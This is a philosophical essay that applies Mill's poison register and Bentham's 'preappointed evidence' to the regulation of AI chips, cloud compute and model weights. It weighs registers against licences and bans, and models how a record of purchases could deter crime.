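# Mill's Poison Register and the Registration of Dual-Use AI Inputs

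## Mill's harm principle and the AI inputs in question

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) was a British philosopher and reformer whose *On Liberty* (1859) defends individual freedom against both the state and public opinion. In its last chapter he discusses the sale of poisons. Because poisons have useful as well as criminal uses, he opposed a ban and proposed that sellers label them and record who bought them. Governments now face a similar choice about the things people need to build or run artificial intelligence (AI): specialised chips, rented computing power, and the files that hold a finished model. The same inputs can help a laboratory look for new drugs or a criminal group write malware. This comparison with poisons is an analogy, and whether it holds depends on the details.

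### The principle and its two maxims

Mill came to the subject with more practical experience than most philosophers. His father, James Mill, was an ally of Jeremy Bentham, the utilitarian who judged actions and institutions by their effects on human happiness. As a young man, Mill edited Bentham's *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, and he took the key term of the poison passage, "preappointed evidence", from Bentham. From the age of seventeen he worked for almost thirty-five years at the East India Company, rising to a post roughly equivalent to undersecretary of state, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill*. He later sat in Parliament for Westminster. Mill credited his wife, Harriet Taylor, with virtual co-authorship of many of his works. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a paper on how to interpret him, cites a recent statistical study of style that supports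 the view that she helped write *On Liberty*.

The central idea of *On Liberty* is the harm principle, which holds that society may use power over a competent adult, against that person's will, only "to prevent harm to others". The person's own good is not a sufficient reason. Mill applied the rule to both legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion, but not to children or to what he called "backward states of society". He disclaimed any appeal to abstract right and treated utility as the final test of every ethical question, in a broad sense that includes people's long-term interests as beings capable of improvement. A register's practical effects therefore matter, and one that deterred no one and drove honest buyers away would be a bad measure on Mill's own terms, even if its requirements looked mild.

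Mill opens chapter V by restating the doctrine as two maxims. The first is that individuals do not answer to society for conduct that concerns only themselves, and other people may only advise them, argue with them or avoid them. The second is that individuals do answer for conduct that damages the interests of others, and society may punish it, by law or by disapproval, if it judges this necessary for its own protection.

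Mill immediately adds that although only harm to others can justify interference, it does not always do so. Someone who wins a post in a competitive examination leaves the losers worse off, but society rightly does nothing about it unless the winner used fraud or force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* describes harm as a reason to restrict liberty that must still be weighed against the evils of the restriction.

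A register is hard to square with Mill's principle because nearly everyone listed in it has done nothing wrong. Interpreters have disagreed since the 1970s about whether Mill would let society burden harmless people to stop harmful ones. On the narrower reading, society may interfere only with conduct that causes harm, or at least belongs to a type that tends to cause it. On the broader reading, it may interfere wherever doing so prevents harm, whoever would have caused it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leans toward the broader reading because Mill accepts that courts may compel witnesses to testify and that the law may require easy rescues. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* is more guarded. Mill was willing to act against people further back in the chain of causes, such as receivers of stolen goods, but the paper leaves open whether he would have interfered with people outside that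 chain.

The witness seems the most useful of these cases. Usually the witness has harmed nobody, but Mill still allows the court to compel an answer because other people need it. A buyer who gives a name and a purpose at the counter also provides information that others may need, though before any crime has happened. If the harm principle permits compelled testimony, it is hard to see how it could rule out registration entirely. Registration does need more justification, because a summons concerns one actual dispute, while a register covers every buyer even though hardly any purchase will lead to a crime.

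### Trade, and the liberty of the buyer

A poison register regulates sales, and Mill holds that trade falls within society's jurisdiction. "Trade is a social act", he writes in *On Liberty*, because whoever offers goods to the public affects other people's interests. Governments had once used that jurisdiction to fix prices and regulate manufacture. Mill thought they had been wrong to do so, because such controls fail to produce the results people want from them, while free competition gives buyers cheaper and better goods. He did not think the controls violated the principle of individual liberty, and he rested the case for free trade on separate grounds that he considered equally solid. Rules against adulterated goods, or for the safety of workers in dangerous trades, are therefore legitimate in principle, and the argument about them is mostly about whether they work.

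Mill then makes an exception for interferences with trade that are "essentially questions of liberty". He lists three: the Maine Law's ban on selling alcohol in that American state, the ban on importing opium into China, and restrictions on the sale of poisons. Each is meant to make an article impossible or difficult to get. Mill objects on behalf of the buyer, who may want the article for a use that concerns nobody else. The seller has no complaint under the harm principle, since selling is a social act.

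Riley (2024), in *Trade, Piecework, and the Liberty Principle*, explains the exception by distinguishing the sale, which is social conduct, from the buyer's later use of the article, which may be entirely private. A government that bans the sale, or makes the price prohibitive for virtually everyone, in effect bans the private use too. Riley takes this to be a limit that no calculation of benefits can override, and holds that it protects the purchase of poisons even when nobody can tell which buyers are dangerous. He is replying to Dale E. Miller, who, as Riley understands him, thinks that society keeps its jurisdiction over trade and should merely refrain from using it where restraint does more good.

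Mill also says of taxes on drink that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" to those who cannot pay the new price, and that a tax meant solely to make drink harder to get differs from a ban only in degree. He accepts taxes to raise necessary revenue. The same reasoning applies to paperwork. Mill's test for a precaution is whether it puts a "material impediment" in the way of lawful buyers. A five-minute form is a nuisance, but a compliance process that only a large company can afford may shut out everyone else.

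Mill's harm principle probably protects buyers of AI inputs less than it protects his buyer of poison. A company that rents thousands of chips to train a model for sale is engaged in trade, so society may regulate it, and whether it should depends on the costs and benefits. Someone who downloads a model for private use on a home computer is much closer to the person Mill wanted to protect. A single rule for both would treat very different claims to liberty as the same.

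### How developers train and run an AI model

Today's leading AI models are neural networks. A network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Software sets the weights during training by feeding the network examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, divides the work into stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad base of information. It takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computing and a good deal of human labour. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

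When someone asks the finished model a question, the computer uses the weights to work out a response, a process called inference. One response takes very little computing compared with a training run, but models produce a great many of them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference already took up the majority of AI computing. Newer "reasoning" systems use even more computing because they generate intermediate steps before they answer.

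"Compute" is the computing power that training and inference need. It comes from specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first developed for rendering images and which perform huge numbers of calculations quickly. A developer can buy the chips or rent time on someone else's, an arrangement called "cloud compute". According to Sastry and colleagues, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that even some of the largest AI developers rely mainly on rented capacity. When a developer rents, a record of chip sales would identify only the owner of the hardware, so identifying the user would require the cloud company's own customer records.

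A chip is a physical object that officials can count and sellers can withhold, and a few firms control key steps in making it. A file of weights, by contrast, is easy to copy. Some developers keep the file to themselves and let customers use the model over the internet; others publish it as an "open-weight" model, which anyone can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open-weight models have significant benefits for research and commerce, particularly for people with few resources, but that developers cannot recall them after release and users can remove their safeguards more easily.

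The size of a training run is usually measured by its number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). FLOP per second measures a chip's speed instead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 chips working without pause would need 5 million seconds, or about 58 days, to reach Grok 4's total. Real runs lose some time to inefficiency. FLOP is convenient for regulators because they can define the number in advance, but Sastry and colleagues warn that it is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and some specialised systems achieve impressive results with far less compute.

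All these inputs are dual-use, meaning they serve both lawful and harmful ends. A model that writes working software can help to write malware, and one that summarises scientific papers may help someone plan an attack. The lawful uses are also spread across many users. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI accounted for 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A general restriction on compute would therefore affect many other users, about whom the public knows little.

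### Registers, licences and prohibitions

Proposals to regulate these inputs are often grouped together as "AI controls", but Mill's argument depends mostly on the differences between them. A register here means a record of who obtained what, when and for what stated purpose, with no permission needed for the transaction.

| Rule | What it requires | Can an authority say no? |
|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer (KYC) rule | A seller verifies who its customers are and keeps the record | No, though the seller may have to turn away people who will not identify themselves |
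| Model registry | An official list gives facts about AI models, their developers, properties and uses | No, unless a model must be on the list before release |
| Reporting threshold | A developer tells an authority about any model or training run above a set size, usually in FLOP | No |
| Licence | A buyer or developer obtains permission before the purchase or activity | Yes |
| Prohibition | Everyone, or everyone in a class, must do without the article or activity | The answer is already no |

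The KYC rule most resembles Mill's poison register, since both apply to a sale and leave the record with the seller. The other two resemble it less, and are closer to a list of poison manufacturers than to a druggist's book of customers. A registry entry or a report describes something a developer has made or plans to make, and it goes to an official body whether or not anyone suspects a crime.

The effect of a scheme depends much less on what the statute calls it than on who can refuse an applicant, on what grounds, and with what burden on the applicant. If officials can delay a registration indefinitely, they are in effect issuing licences. If a cloud company must refuse any customer whose stated purpose looks doubtful, the company is licensing on the state's behalf. But a licence that every applicant receives the same day may burden honest users no more than a register does.

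It also matters who needs the licence. In *On Liberty*, Mill would license only people of known respectability to keep public houses, and would withdraw the licence after repeated breaches of the peace. He rejected limiting the number of houses to make drink harder to get, and he did not require drinkers to have a licence. By the same logic, licensing the operator of a data centre is a smaller step than licensing each of its customers.

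Sastry and colleagues describe proposals of nearly every type in the table, including a licence for access to large amounts of compute. Supporters want it because it would let regulators act before a dangerous model exists. Critics reply that it could keep out competitors, concentrate power and give established companies too much influence over the regulator. Some prohibitions already exist, such as American export controls that bar the sale of certain advanced chips to Chinese organisations.

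If an input has both valuable and dangerous uses, does Mill's reasoning favour recording who obtains it over forbidding it or requiring permission?

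## The argument of the poison passage

Mill gives his answer for poisons in one long paragraph of *On Liberty*, much of it about policing. He says the sale of poisons "opens a new question" about how far the state may invade liberty to prevent crime or accident. His argument about crime runs as follows.

1. The government may take precautions against crime before anyone commits it, as well as detect and punish it afterwards.
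2. This preventive function is far more open to abuse than punishment, because almost any legitimate freedom makes some offence easier.
3. If people bought and used poisons only to commit murder, the government would be right to ban their manufacture and sale.
4. People also want poisons for innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers falls on every other buyer too.
5. The government should therefore choose precautions that make criminal use difficult and cost lawful buyers almost nothing in liberty.

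### Why poisons are a hard case

Mill thinks officials could describe nearly any freedom as a help to criminals, "and fairly too". Someone who rents a room, buys a kitchen knife or studies chemistry gains some ability to commit an offence. If that were enough to justify restraint, hardly any freedom would survive. An official who wants to restrict an article therefore has to show more than that it is useful to criminals.

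Mill allows an officer, or even a private person, to step in when they see someone "evidently preparing to commit a crime". But a poison buyer's purpose is seldom evident. Riley (1998), in *Mill on Liberty*, gives the example of a buyer who may be about to murder his wife or may want to keep insects off his garden plants. If the druggist knew which, the case would be easy, because society has the authority to prevent a murder but not to interfere with gardening.

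Mill considers an article with no lawful use and an article with many, but he does not say how much lawful use is enough to rule out a ban. He leaves open, for example, what should happen if nine buyers in ten are criminals. David Brink, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Mill's moral and political thought, points out that Mill sets no threshold of risk for the harm principle in general. Brink suggests that the threshold should fall as the possible harm grows, so that a small chance of a very grave harm could justify regulation. This is sensible, and it matters for any article more dangerous than arsenic. Applied without limit, though, it would undermine Mill's warning about prevention, since an anxious official can imagine a disaster following from almost anything.

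### Labels, certificates and the register

Mill thinks the law may require a label that states the danger, because "the buyer cannot wish not to know" that the article is poisonous. This part of the argument is about accidents, since a label does little to stop a murderer who already knows what arsenic does. As in Mill's example of a person about to cross an unsafe bridge, a competent adult facing danger to himself should receive a warning and then decide whether to take the risk.

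Mill rejects a rule that every buyer must bring a certificate from a medical practitioner, because it would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses. Mill does not elaborate, but a farmer with rats has no illness for a doctor to certify and would still have to pay for the doctor's time. Such a certificate is in effect a licence, since the doctor can refuse it. Mill's stated objection, however, is to the expense and difficulty of getting one, and he does not say that a buyer should never need anyone's permission. His objection might not apply to a free certificate that every honest buyer could get on the spot, even though someone could still refuse it.

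He also objects only to requiring the certificate "in all cases". His own scheme lets a buyer with a prescription do without a witness.

Mill recommends a register, a form of Bentham's "preappointed evidence" modelled on the signatures and witnesses that the law requires for contracts. The seller would have to record several facts, and sometimes a third person would have to attend.

| Requirement | What it could supply later |
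|---|---|
| Exact time of the sale | A date to compare with an illness or a death |
| Buyer's name and address | A person for the police to question |
| Precise quality and quantity sold | A way to check how much the buyer has used, and whether it matches the poison in a victim |
| Buyer's stated purpose | An answer that investigators can test against the facts |
| A third person at the sale, when there is no prescription | Someone besides the seller who can confirm who bought the poison |

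Mill explains only the last of these. The witness is there "to bring home the fact to the purchaser" if there is later reason to suspect a crime. The uses given for the other entries are inferences, though fairly safe ones.

Mill would have the seller ask the buyer's purpose and write down the answer, but he does not tell the seller to judge whether the answer is good enough. A buyer who says the poison is for rats can therefore buy it even if the seller has doubts. The seller could refuse a buyer who announced a murder, since a private person may stop someone who is plainly preparing one. Mill does not say what should happen if a buyer refuses to answer. Riley treats the formalities as a condition of sale, which implies that such a buyer could not buy the poison. Even this register therefore involves a small power of refusal, but any buyer can avoid it by complying.

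The need for a witness is probably the most burdensome requirement. A buyer has to find someone willing to come to the shop, and that person then learns about a purchase the buyer may have preferred to keep private. Mill apparently thought this acceptable for something so dangerous.

### The double test

Mill ends the passage by judging the whole scheme on two conditions, both of which a precaution has to meet. The rules would "in general be no material impediment" to people who want to buy the poison, yet they would greatly hinder anyone who hoped to misuse it "without detection". A ban fails because lawful buyers cannot get the article, and the universal certificate fails because it makes the article expensive for them. A label doesn't stop them from getting it but hardly hinders a murderer, so Mill has to defend it as a protection against accidents.

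The register can meet both conditions because an entry in it burdens a murderer far more than an honest buyer. Suppose one buyer in 100,000 intends to kill. If a certificate costs a day's wages, the 99,999 honest buyers together lose 99,999 days' wages, and the murderer can pay the fee like anyone else. If registration takes five minutes, the honest buyers together lose about 8,300 hours, or roughly 830 ten-hour working days. The murderer also loses five minutes, but leaves behind a name, a date and a quantity that may lead to a conviction. The figures are invented, but they show why Mill preferred recording purchases to making them more expensive.

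Mill words both conditions carefully. "In general" allows for a few buyers who will find registration hard, such as someone with no fixed address. He says the register involves no infringement of liberty "worth taking into account", admitting that it may involve a slight one. He also calls it "the only mode apparent to me", which leaves open that someone might think of a better one.

The condition about misuse concerns detection. Mill's scheme deters buyers who expect an investigation and want to avoid being caught. Registering arsenic does not make it harder to poison someone with it, and Mill does not suggest otherwise.

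### Offenders, taxes and public houses

The pages after the poison passage show that Mill's position is more complicated than "register, never license".

Mill next considers a person convicted of violence while drunk. He thinks the law should ordinarily leave drunkenness alone, but he finds it "perfectly legitimate" to place this person under a special restriction, "personal to himself", with a penalty for being found drunk again and a heavier punishment for any further offence committed while drunk. Riley explains that, given this person's record, drinking that would otherwise concern only the drinker carries a significant probability of violence to others. The restriction would be unjustified for most drinkers, who have no such record.

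By the same reasoning, the law could presumably forbid a convicted poisoner to buy poison, though Mill does not say so. Such a ban would be awkward in practice, because the druggist would have to identify every buyer in order to refuse one. The register already collects names, so it would make the ban possible to enforce, but the druggist would have to check each buyer against a list as well as keep records.

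Mill objects to taxes meant to deter drinkers but approves of taxes for revenue, up to the point that yields the most money, because the state has to tax something and should choose goods that people can best spare. He therefore judges taxes by their purpose, but poison rules by their effect on buyers. A registration scheme could fail either test. A fee set high to discourage buyers would be a partial prohibition, and a fee set without that intention might still keep poor buyers out.

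Public houses are the clearest case in which Mill accepts a licence. He would license only keepers of "known or vouched-for respectability" and regulate opening hours so that the authorities can keep watch, because offences against society are especially likely to begin there. He objects to limiting the number of houses on grounds similar to those in his argument about poisons, that a limit inconveniences everyone because some people would abuse the opportunity. He adds that such a policy treats the working classes as children.

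Elsewhere in the chapter, Mill adds that dealers in drink should be supervised because they profit from drunkenness. This interest "justifies the State in imposing restrictions and requiring guarantees" that would otherwise infringe legitimate liberty. He still rejects prohibition, because people who drink moderately need someone to buy from.

These cases suggest that Mill cared less about whether a rule was called a licence than about whom it burdened and why. He would license a seller whose premises attract crime and restrict a person whom a court had already found dangerous. But he consistently opposed making an article scarce or expensive for people who had given no grounds for suspicion.

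### Burdening buyers who harm nobody

Someone who buys arsenic to kill rats, and uses it only for that, harms nobody. Under Mill's scheme, that buyer must still give a name, an address and a reason, and perhaps bring a witness. The harm principle allows compulsion only to prevent harm to others, which raises the question of whether it allows compelling a buyer who was never going to cause any.

D. G. Brown defended the narrower reading, on which only harmful conduct is open to interference, in "Mill on Liberty and Morality" (1972). Lyons notes in *Liberty and Harm to Others* (1979) that Brown's "harmful" includes conduct that is at least dangerous. A farmer's purchase of rat poison seems to fall outside even this broader sense.

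Brown's reading can still allow a register, but both ways of defending this have problems. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* allows the reading to cover harmless actions of a type that tends to cause harm, but very few purchases of poison end in a crime. If so weak a tendency is enough, the reading would also cover buying kitchen knives and renting rooms, and Mill's warning about prevention would have no force. Alternatively, a defender of Brown could say that the law burdens only the seller, whose trade is a social act. Mill does place the duty of recording on the seller. Yet a buyer who refuses to answer presumably gets no poison, and Mill says that restrictions of this kind are objectionable because they infringe the buyer's liberty.

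A better defence of the register is that it burdens buyers too little to count as interference. This fits Mill's remark that the infringement is not worth taking into account. The defence also gives innocent buyers strong protection, because it would not justify a register that became a real burden, however many murders that register prevented.

David Lyons defended the broader reading, on which interference need only prevent harm, whoever would have caused it. This makes the register easy to justify, because entries from everyone help the police find the few who kill. Lyons's reading also makes better sense of the duty to rescue. Mill believed that a person who fails to save a life causes harm by inaction. As The Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire* explains, Brown disagreed, arguing that if a third party pushes someone into the water and a bystander does nothing, it does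 not follow that the bystander caused the drowning. If Brown is right, Mill needs the broader principle to justify compelling a rescue.

An obvious objection to the wider principle is that it has no clear limit. The philosopher John Harris imagined a "survival lottery" that would select a healthy person at random and use that person's organs to save two or more patients. Such a lottery might well prevent more harm than it caused, but The Victorian Web says Mill probably would not have accepted it. In all his examples, the person compelled bears a slight burden and can resume normal life afterwards, while the harm prevented is grave. The Victorian Web also gives some evidence for a limit on sacrifice, under which nobody should have to give up more than each beneficiary stands to lose. Spending a few minutes at a druggist's counter is well within that limit when somebody's life is at stake.

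The same work considers an objection from the philosopher H. J. McCloskey about a man who goes on fishing while someone drowns nearby. McCloskey asks what is left of the protected private sphere if society may interfere with fishing, which concerns only the fisherman. The reply is that society would be interrupting his fishing to save a life, not prohibiting fishing as such. Similarly, registration delays a purchase without prohibiting it.

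Mill's views on prostitution have become a test of the two readings. The Contagious Diseases Acts of the 1860s tried to limit sexually transmitted disease by restricting prostitutes, and Mill opposed them in evidence to a Royal Commission. Mark Tunick has argued that only Brown's reading explains this opposition, because the male clients were the ones who infected innocent people. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* replies that Mill objected to singling out the women. He said that if anyone had to be examined, men should be too, which implies that he did not rule out examining the women. The reply persuasively shows that Mill would consider burdening people other than the immediate cause of a harm, but a prostitute with an infection is still closer to the harm than a farmer who buys poison to kill rats.

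That difference also limits the usefulness of a compromise the paper takes from Samuel LaSelva, who would allow interference with anyone who is part of the sequence of events leading to harm. This would cover a druggist who sells to a murderer, but the register also includes the farmer who bought arsenic from the same shop the week before and had no part in that sequence.

Perhaps the best textual support for registering the farmer comes from an earlier chapter of *On Liberty*, where Mill says that everyone must bear a share of the work and sacrifice needed to protect society and its members. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* uses this passage to explain why society may compel testimony and easy rescues, but it would explain the register equally well. An innocent buyer's entry is then a small contribution to a system that protects everyone, including the buyer, and carries no accusation. Mill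 wanted such shares to follow "some equitable principle", and it seems fair enough that people who want a dangerous article should do the little extra work that makes its sale safer.

Brink, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds his own restriction to the harm-preventing reading. He thinks Mill's principle is most defensible if it protects basic liberties, such as those of conscience, expression, association, and tastes and pursuits, and leaves other liberties to ordinary judgements of benefit. Buying poison without giving a name hardly looks like a basic liberty, so on this view a register would need only a modest justification. But Mill lists the restriction of poison sales among matters that are "essentially questions of liberty". He evidently thought the buyer had something important at stake, probably the freedom to pursue a harmless occupation or hobby without asking permission.

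Riley starts from the seller's ignorance of what the buyer intends. Until someone knows this, neither of Mill's two maxims clearly applies, and it would be a mistake to discard either in advance. He therefore regards registration as a reasonable compromise that gives weight to both. This describes the moment of sale well, but the buyer's intention usually stays unknown afterwards. Nobody checks what a farmer does with his arsenic, and nobody consults the register unless someone dies, so the compromise is permanent for nearly every buyer.

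Riley also limits which purchases are protected. The buyer's right covers goods that have harmless uses and that producers can keep making at a competitive cost. It may not cover purchases large enough to disrupt the market, or purchases of goods in fixed supply, because these can injure other buyers. Few people could buy enough arsenic to disrupt its market, but a company that bought most of a year's output of advanced chips would have a weaker claim than the farmer, even if all its purposes were innocent.

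Interpreters also disagree about what Mill counted as harm. Some hold that he meant only the violation of rights. Piers Norris Turner has argued against them for a broader conception, and Riley objects that on Turner's account mere displeasure or distress would count. The dispute matters in practice after a well-publicised poisoning, when many people are frightened. If their distress counts as harm, it is a reason to restrict buyers, whose protection then depends on the balance of costs and benefits. Otherwise, only the danger of actual poisoning can justify a rule.

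Brown and Lyons would probably reach the same verdict on a five-minute entry in a druggist's book, but they disagree about heavier burdens. If proper identification took a month and cost a week's wages, but prevented several murders a year, then on Brown's reading the state would be imposing a serious burden on people whose conduct endangers no one, and the murders prevented could not make that legitimate. Lyons's principle would at least permit the state to consider the requirement, and the decision would depend on how many lawful buyers gave up on buying and whether a less burdensome check would have worked as well.

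## How preappointed evidence deters crime

Taking five minutes from every honest buyer is reasonable only if the register prevents some poisonings or helps convict poisoners. Mill's reasons for expecting that it will come from the law of evidence.

### Bentham's concept and the contract example

Preappointed evidence is evidence, such as a signed and witnessed deed, that the law requires people to create before any dispute or crime occurs, in case proof is needed later. Most evidence arises by accident, as when a neighbour looks out of the window or a thief drops a letter. Bentham, in *The Works, Volume VI* (1843), lists the uses of preappointed evidence as "anti-litigious" and "statistic", by which he presumably means preventing lawsuits and supplying figures.

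Mill knew the theory well from editing Bentham's *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*. *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXXI* (1989), edited by John Robson, describes how this came about. Bentham had written the papers between 1802 and 1812, starting the treatise three times without looking back at his earlier attempts. James Mill worked on them in 1809 and found the preappointed part "remarkably interesting", though that didn't make it quicker to get through. His son took over around the end of 1824, aged eighteen. He merged the three manuscripts, simplified Bentham's longest sentences, read the main treatises on English evidence law to fill the gaps, and saw five volumes through the press by May 1827. He would have preferred to stay anonymous, but Bentham insisted on naming him.

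In *On Liberty*, Mill uses contracts to illustrate preappointed evidence. Suppose a man falsely claims that his neighbour agreed to sell him a house. He would need only a convincing manner if courts enforced any agreement that one party swore to, but if they require signatures and witnesses, he must forge a signature and find people willing to lie for him. Bentham's *Principles of the Penal Code* adds other details for a deed to record, including the hour and the house in which the parties signed it. Bentham thought a forger "would hardly dare" to invent so much and would be easier to catch if he tried.

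Mill's comparison of poison sales with contracts is weaker than he makes it look. Contract formalities can make a fraud fail, because a person with a false contract needs a court to accept it and the court can refuse. A murderer who already has the arsenic needs nothing from a court, so an entry in a poison book can only help to expose his crime.

Bentham's view of missing formalities carries over better. He thought courts should generally treat an omission as grounds for suspicion rather than void the document. If the government published clear instructions, people acting in good faith would follow them for their own security, and anyone who did not would look dishonest unless ignorance or circumstances explained it. Similarly, once nearly everyone registers arsenic, an unregistered packet is itself evidence. This works only while registration is easy. If it is slow or expensive, many honest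 people will avoid it too, and the police will learn very little from a missing entry.

### Bentham's rule for poisons

Mill credits Bentham with the phrase "preappointed evidence" but does not mention that Bentham had also proposed recording poison sales. Bentham made the proposal in a chapter of *Principles of the Penal Code* about stopping offenders while they are still preparing. He says the law cannot ban poisons altogether, since every active medicine is a poison in some dose. But the law can require the seller to know the purchaser, have witnesses and enter the sale in a separate book, with some latitude for unexpected cases.

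Étienne Dumont edited Bentham's manuscripts in French and published the collection containing this work in 1802. Richard Hildreth translated it back into English from Dumont's version, which Hart, in *Bentham*, calls "very free". The English text is therefore a safer guide to the substance of the proposal than to Bentham's wording.

Bentham was less confident than Mill that the rule would be worth the trouble. He thought that whether its advantages would outweigh the "embarrassments" it caused depended on the habits of the people. The precautions would be necessary where poisoning was frequent, as in ancient Rome. Mill sets no such condition, probably because he thought the burden on honest buyers too small to matter, but even a light burden is pointless where poisoning is very rare.

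Bentham also wanted to restrict knowledge. He proposed that instructions for detecting and treating poisoning should circulate in Latin among clergymen and doctors, because a murderer could learn from the same facts. He wanted everyone to know about common hazards, such as hemlock, which people mistake for parsley. Mill's label similarly informs the public, but his scheme has no comparable restriction on knowledge.

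Bentham's suggested rule for paper is closer to Mill's register in one respect, because it records an innocent article to prevent its use in a crime. The law would require a particular kind of paper for deeds, and retailers would have to mark it with the date of sale and the names of buyer and seller. A forger in 1820 who wanted to fake a deed from 1800 would then need paper that a shop had sold by 1800. Bentham remarks that the dealers' books "would be true registers". He was willing to limit the number of dealers, which Mill does not propose for druggists, but buyers would not need anyone's approval.

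### The arithmetic of deterrence

Bentham believed that most offenders act only because they have great hopes of "remaining unknown". A register reduces that hope. Mill offers no formula, but a simple model shows how the reduction could deter someone. A would-be offender holds back when

chance of being caught and punished × penalty > gain from the crime.

Suppose a man expects a gain of 10 from poisoning a relative, perhaps through an inheritance, and would count the punishment as a loss of 100. If the chance of punishment is 5%, the expected penalty is 5, and the crime looks worthwhile. A register that raises the chance to 25% also raises the expected penalty to 25, which is more than he expects to gain. Any chance of punishment above 10% would deter him.

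The same register changes the decision only for people whose expected gain lies between 5 and 25. Someone who expects a gain of 3 was already deterred at 5%, and someone who expects a gain of 40 will go ahead even at 25%. The number of murders it prevents therefore depends on how many would-be murderers fall in that range, which can't be learned by inspecting the druggist's book.

The state could also reach an expected penalty of 25 by leaving the chance at 5% and making the punishment five times as severe. Mill would have reason to prefer the register, which places a small burden on every buyer but does not require very harsh sentences. In either case, deterrence depends on what offenders believe the chance to be. A register they have not heard of will not deter them, however many convictions it produces, at least until they learn of those convictions.

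### What has to go right

The model assumes that a register entry can lead to punishment, which requires several things to be true.

The buyer's recorded identity must be genuine. If a stranger buys arsenic from a London druggist under the name John Brown of Lambeth, the record leads to the wrong man or to a dozen wrong men. Bentham complained that shared surnames already cast suspicion on so many people that they could protect the guilty one. He admired the English sailors who tattooed their names on their wrists, though he conceded that public opinion would not allow the practice to become general. His poison rule guards against false names by requiring the seller to know the purchaser. The Spectator of 1 September 1849 similarly suggested that two persons should be present at a sale and that the seller should know one of them, except when preparing a prescription. Mill asks for "some third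 person" but does not require the seller to know anybody, so on his wording two strangers could vouch for each other.

Investigators must also be able to trace the article from the buyer to the harm. Arsenic has no colour, taste or smell, and if a doctor puts the death down to cholera, nobody will visit the druggist. Even when a chemist finds arsenic in the body, half a dozen households in the village may have bought some to kill rats. Proving that a person bought poison doesn't prove that she gave it to the victim, as prosecutors found in the case of Madeleine Smith in 1857.

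The record has to survive, and someone has to consult it. A fire in the shop may destroy the only copy. Bentham saw this weakness in marriage registers, which existed in only one copy, and wanted a more general office to keep a transcript of each parish's register. A book that survives may still be useless. If a man from Leeds buys his arsenic in Bristol, the Leeds police may search every druggist's book in town and find no record of the sale.

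The offender must also be within reach of punishment and care about it. A poisoner who boards a ship the same night may escape even if the register entry is perfect. Bentham noted that St Petersburg and Riga tried to stop debtors from fleeing by refusing travellers a passport until they had advertised their departure several times in the gazettes. Punishment can also fail when the offender stays in the country. According to *Principles of the Penal Code*, the cheapest prosecution in an English court cost £28, almost enough to keep an ordinary family for a year, and the prosecutor had to pay it. A poisoner who intends to die with the victim is harder to deter, because no penalty matters to that person.

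The register works only if all four conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. In the example, the police would catch 5% of poisoners without any register. To bring the total to 25%, the register must lead to the punishment of about 21% of those who would otherwise have escaped. Four independent conditions that each hold 68% of the time are just enough, since 0.68⁴ is about 0.21. If poisoners learn to give false names and the identity condition holds only 10% of the time, the total chance of punishment drops to about 8%. The expected penalty then drops to 8, and the man with a gain of 10 goes ahead, even though the other three conditions are as likely to hold as before and honest buyers still spend the same five minutes.

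Finally, society must be able to withstand the first offence, because a register doesn't deter every crime and relies on punishing those that occur to keep the threat credible. Suppose ten people a year would commit a poisoning without a register, and the register deters eight. Two people still die, which is terrible, but the community can still investigate and punish the poisoners. If each crime could kill 100,000 people, for instance by starting an epidemic, an equally successful register could leave 200,000 dead, and a catastrophe of that size might leave no one able to punish the culprits.

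### Proof, deterrence and early warning

A record can help convict someone after a crime, discourage someone from committing one, or warn an authority in time to stop it. People who defend registers often don't distinguish these functions, although a register may do one well and fail at another.

A poison register can help prove murder even if the murderer did not know or care about it. A careless poisoner who signs his own name may hang because of it. Deterrence depends on would-be poisoners expecting someone to check the register, whether or not anyone ever does. Historic UK's *Poison Panic*, a popular history, says that a register could prove that the accused, or someone close to them, had bought arsenic, and separately that it "might put off any would-be murderers".

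Early warning requires someone to read the entries before anyone is hurt. If a man buys a little arsenic from each of five druggists in one week, each druggist sees an ordinary sale. Only a person who compares all five books will notice the pattern, and that person then needs the authority to act, even if only to visit the man and ask about his purchases.

Mill defends the poison register as a means of proof and deterrence. The witness he proposes and his comparison with contracts both concern proof in a later dispute, and his condition about detection concerns deterrence. He leaves the books with the sellers and assigns nobody to read them before a crime is suspected.

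Bentham had gone further towards an active system. *Bentham on Preventive Police* (Quinn, 2021) explains that he drafted bills in 1798 and 1799 for the police reformer Patrick Colquhoun, one of which would have set up a central Board of Police to license dealers in second-hand goods. The licences were meant to raise money for the police and supply information for deterring, detecting and apprehending criminals. Only a shortened version of one bill, on policing the Thames, became law, in 1800. Information sent to a central board can serve as a warning much more easily than entries scattered among druggists' shops, but collecting it also gives officials far more knowledge of private dealings.

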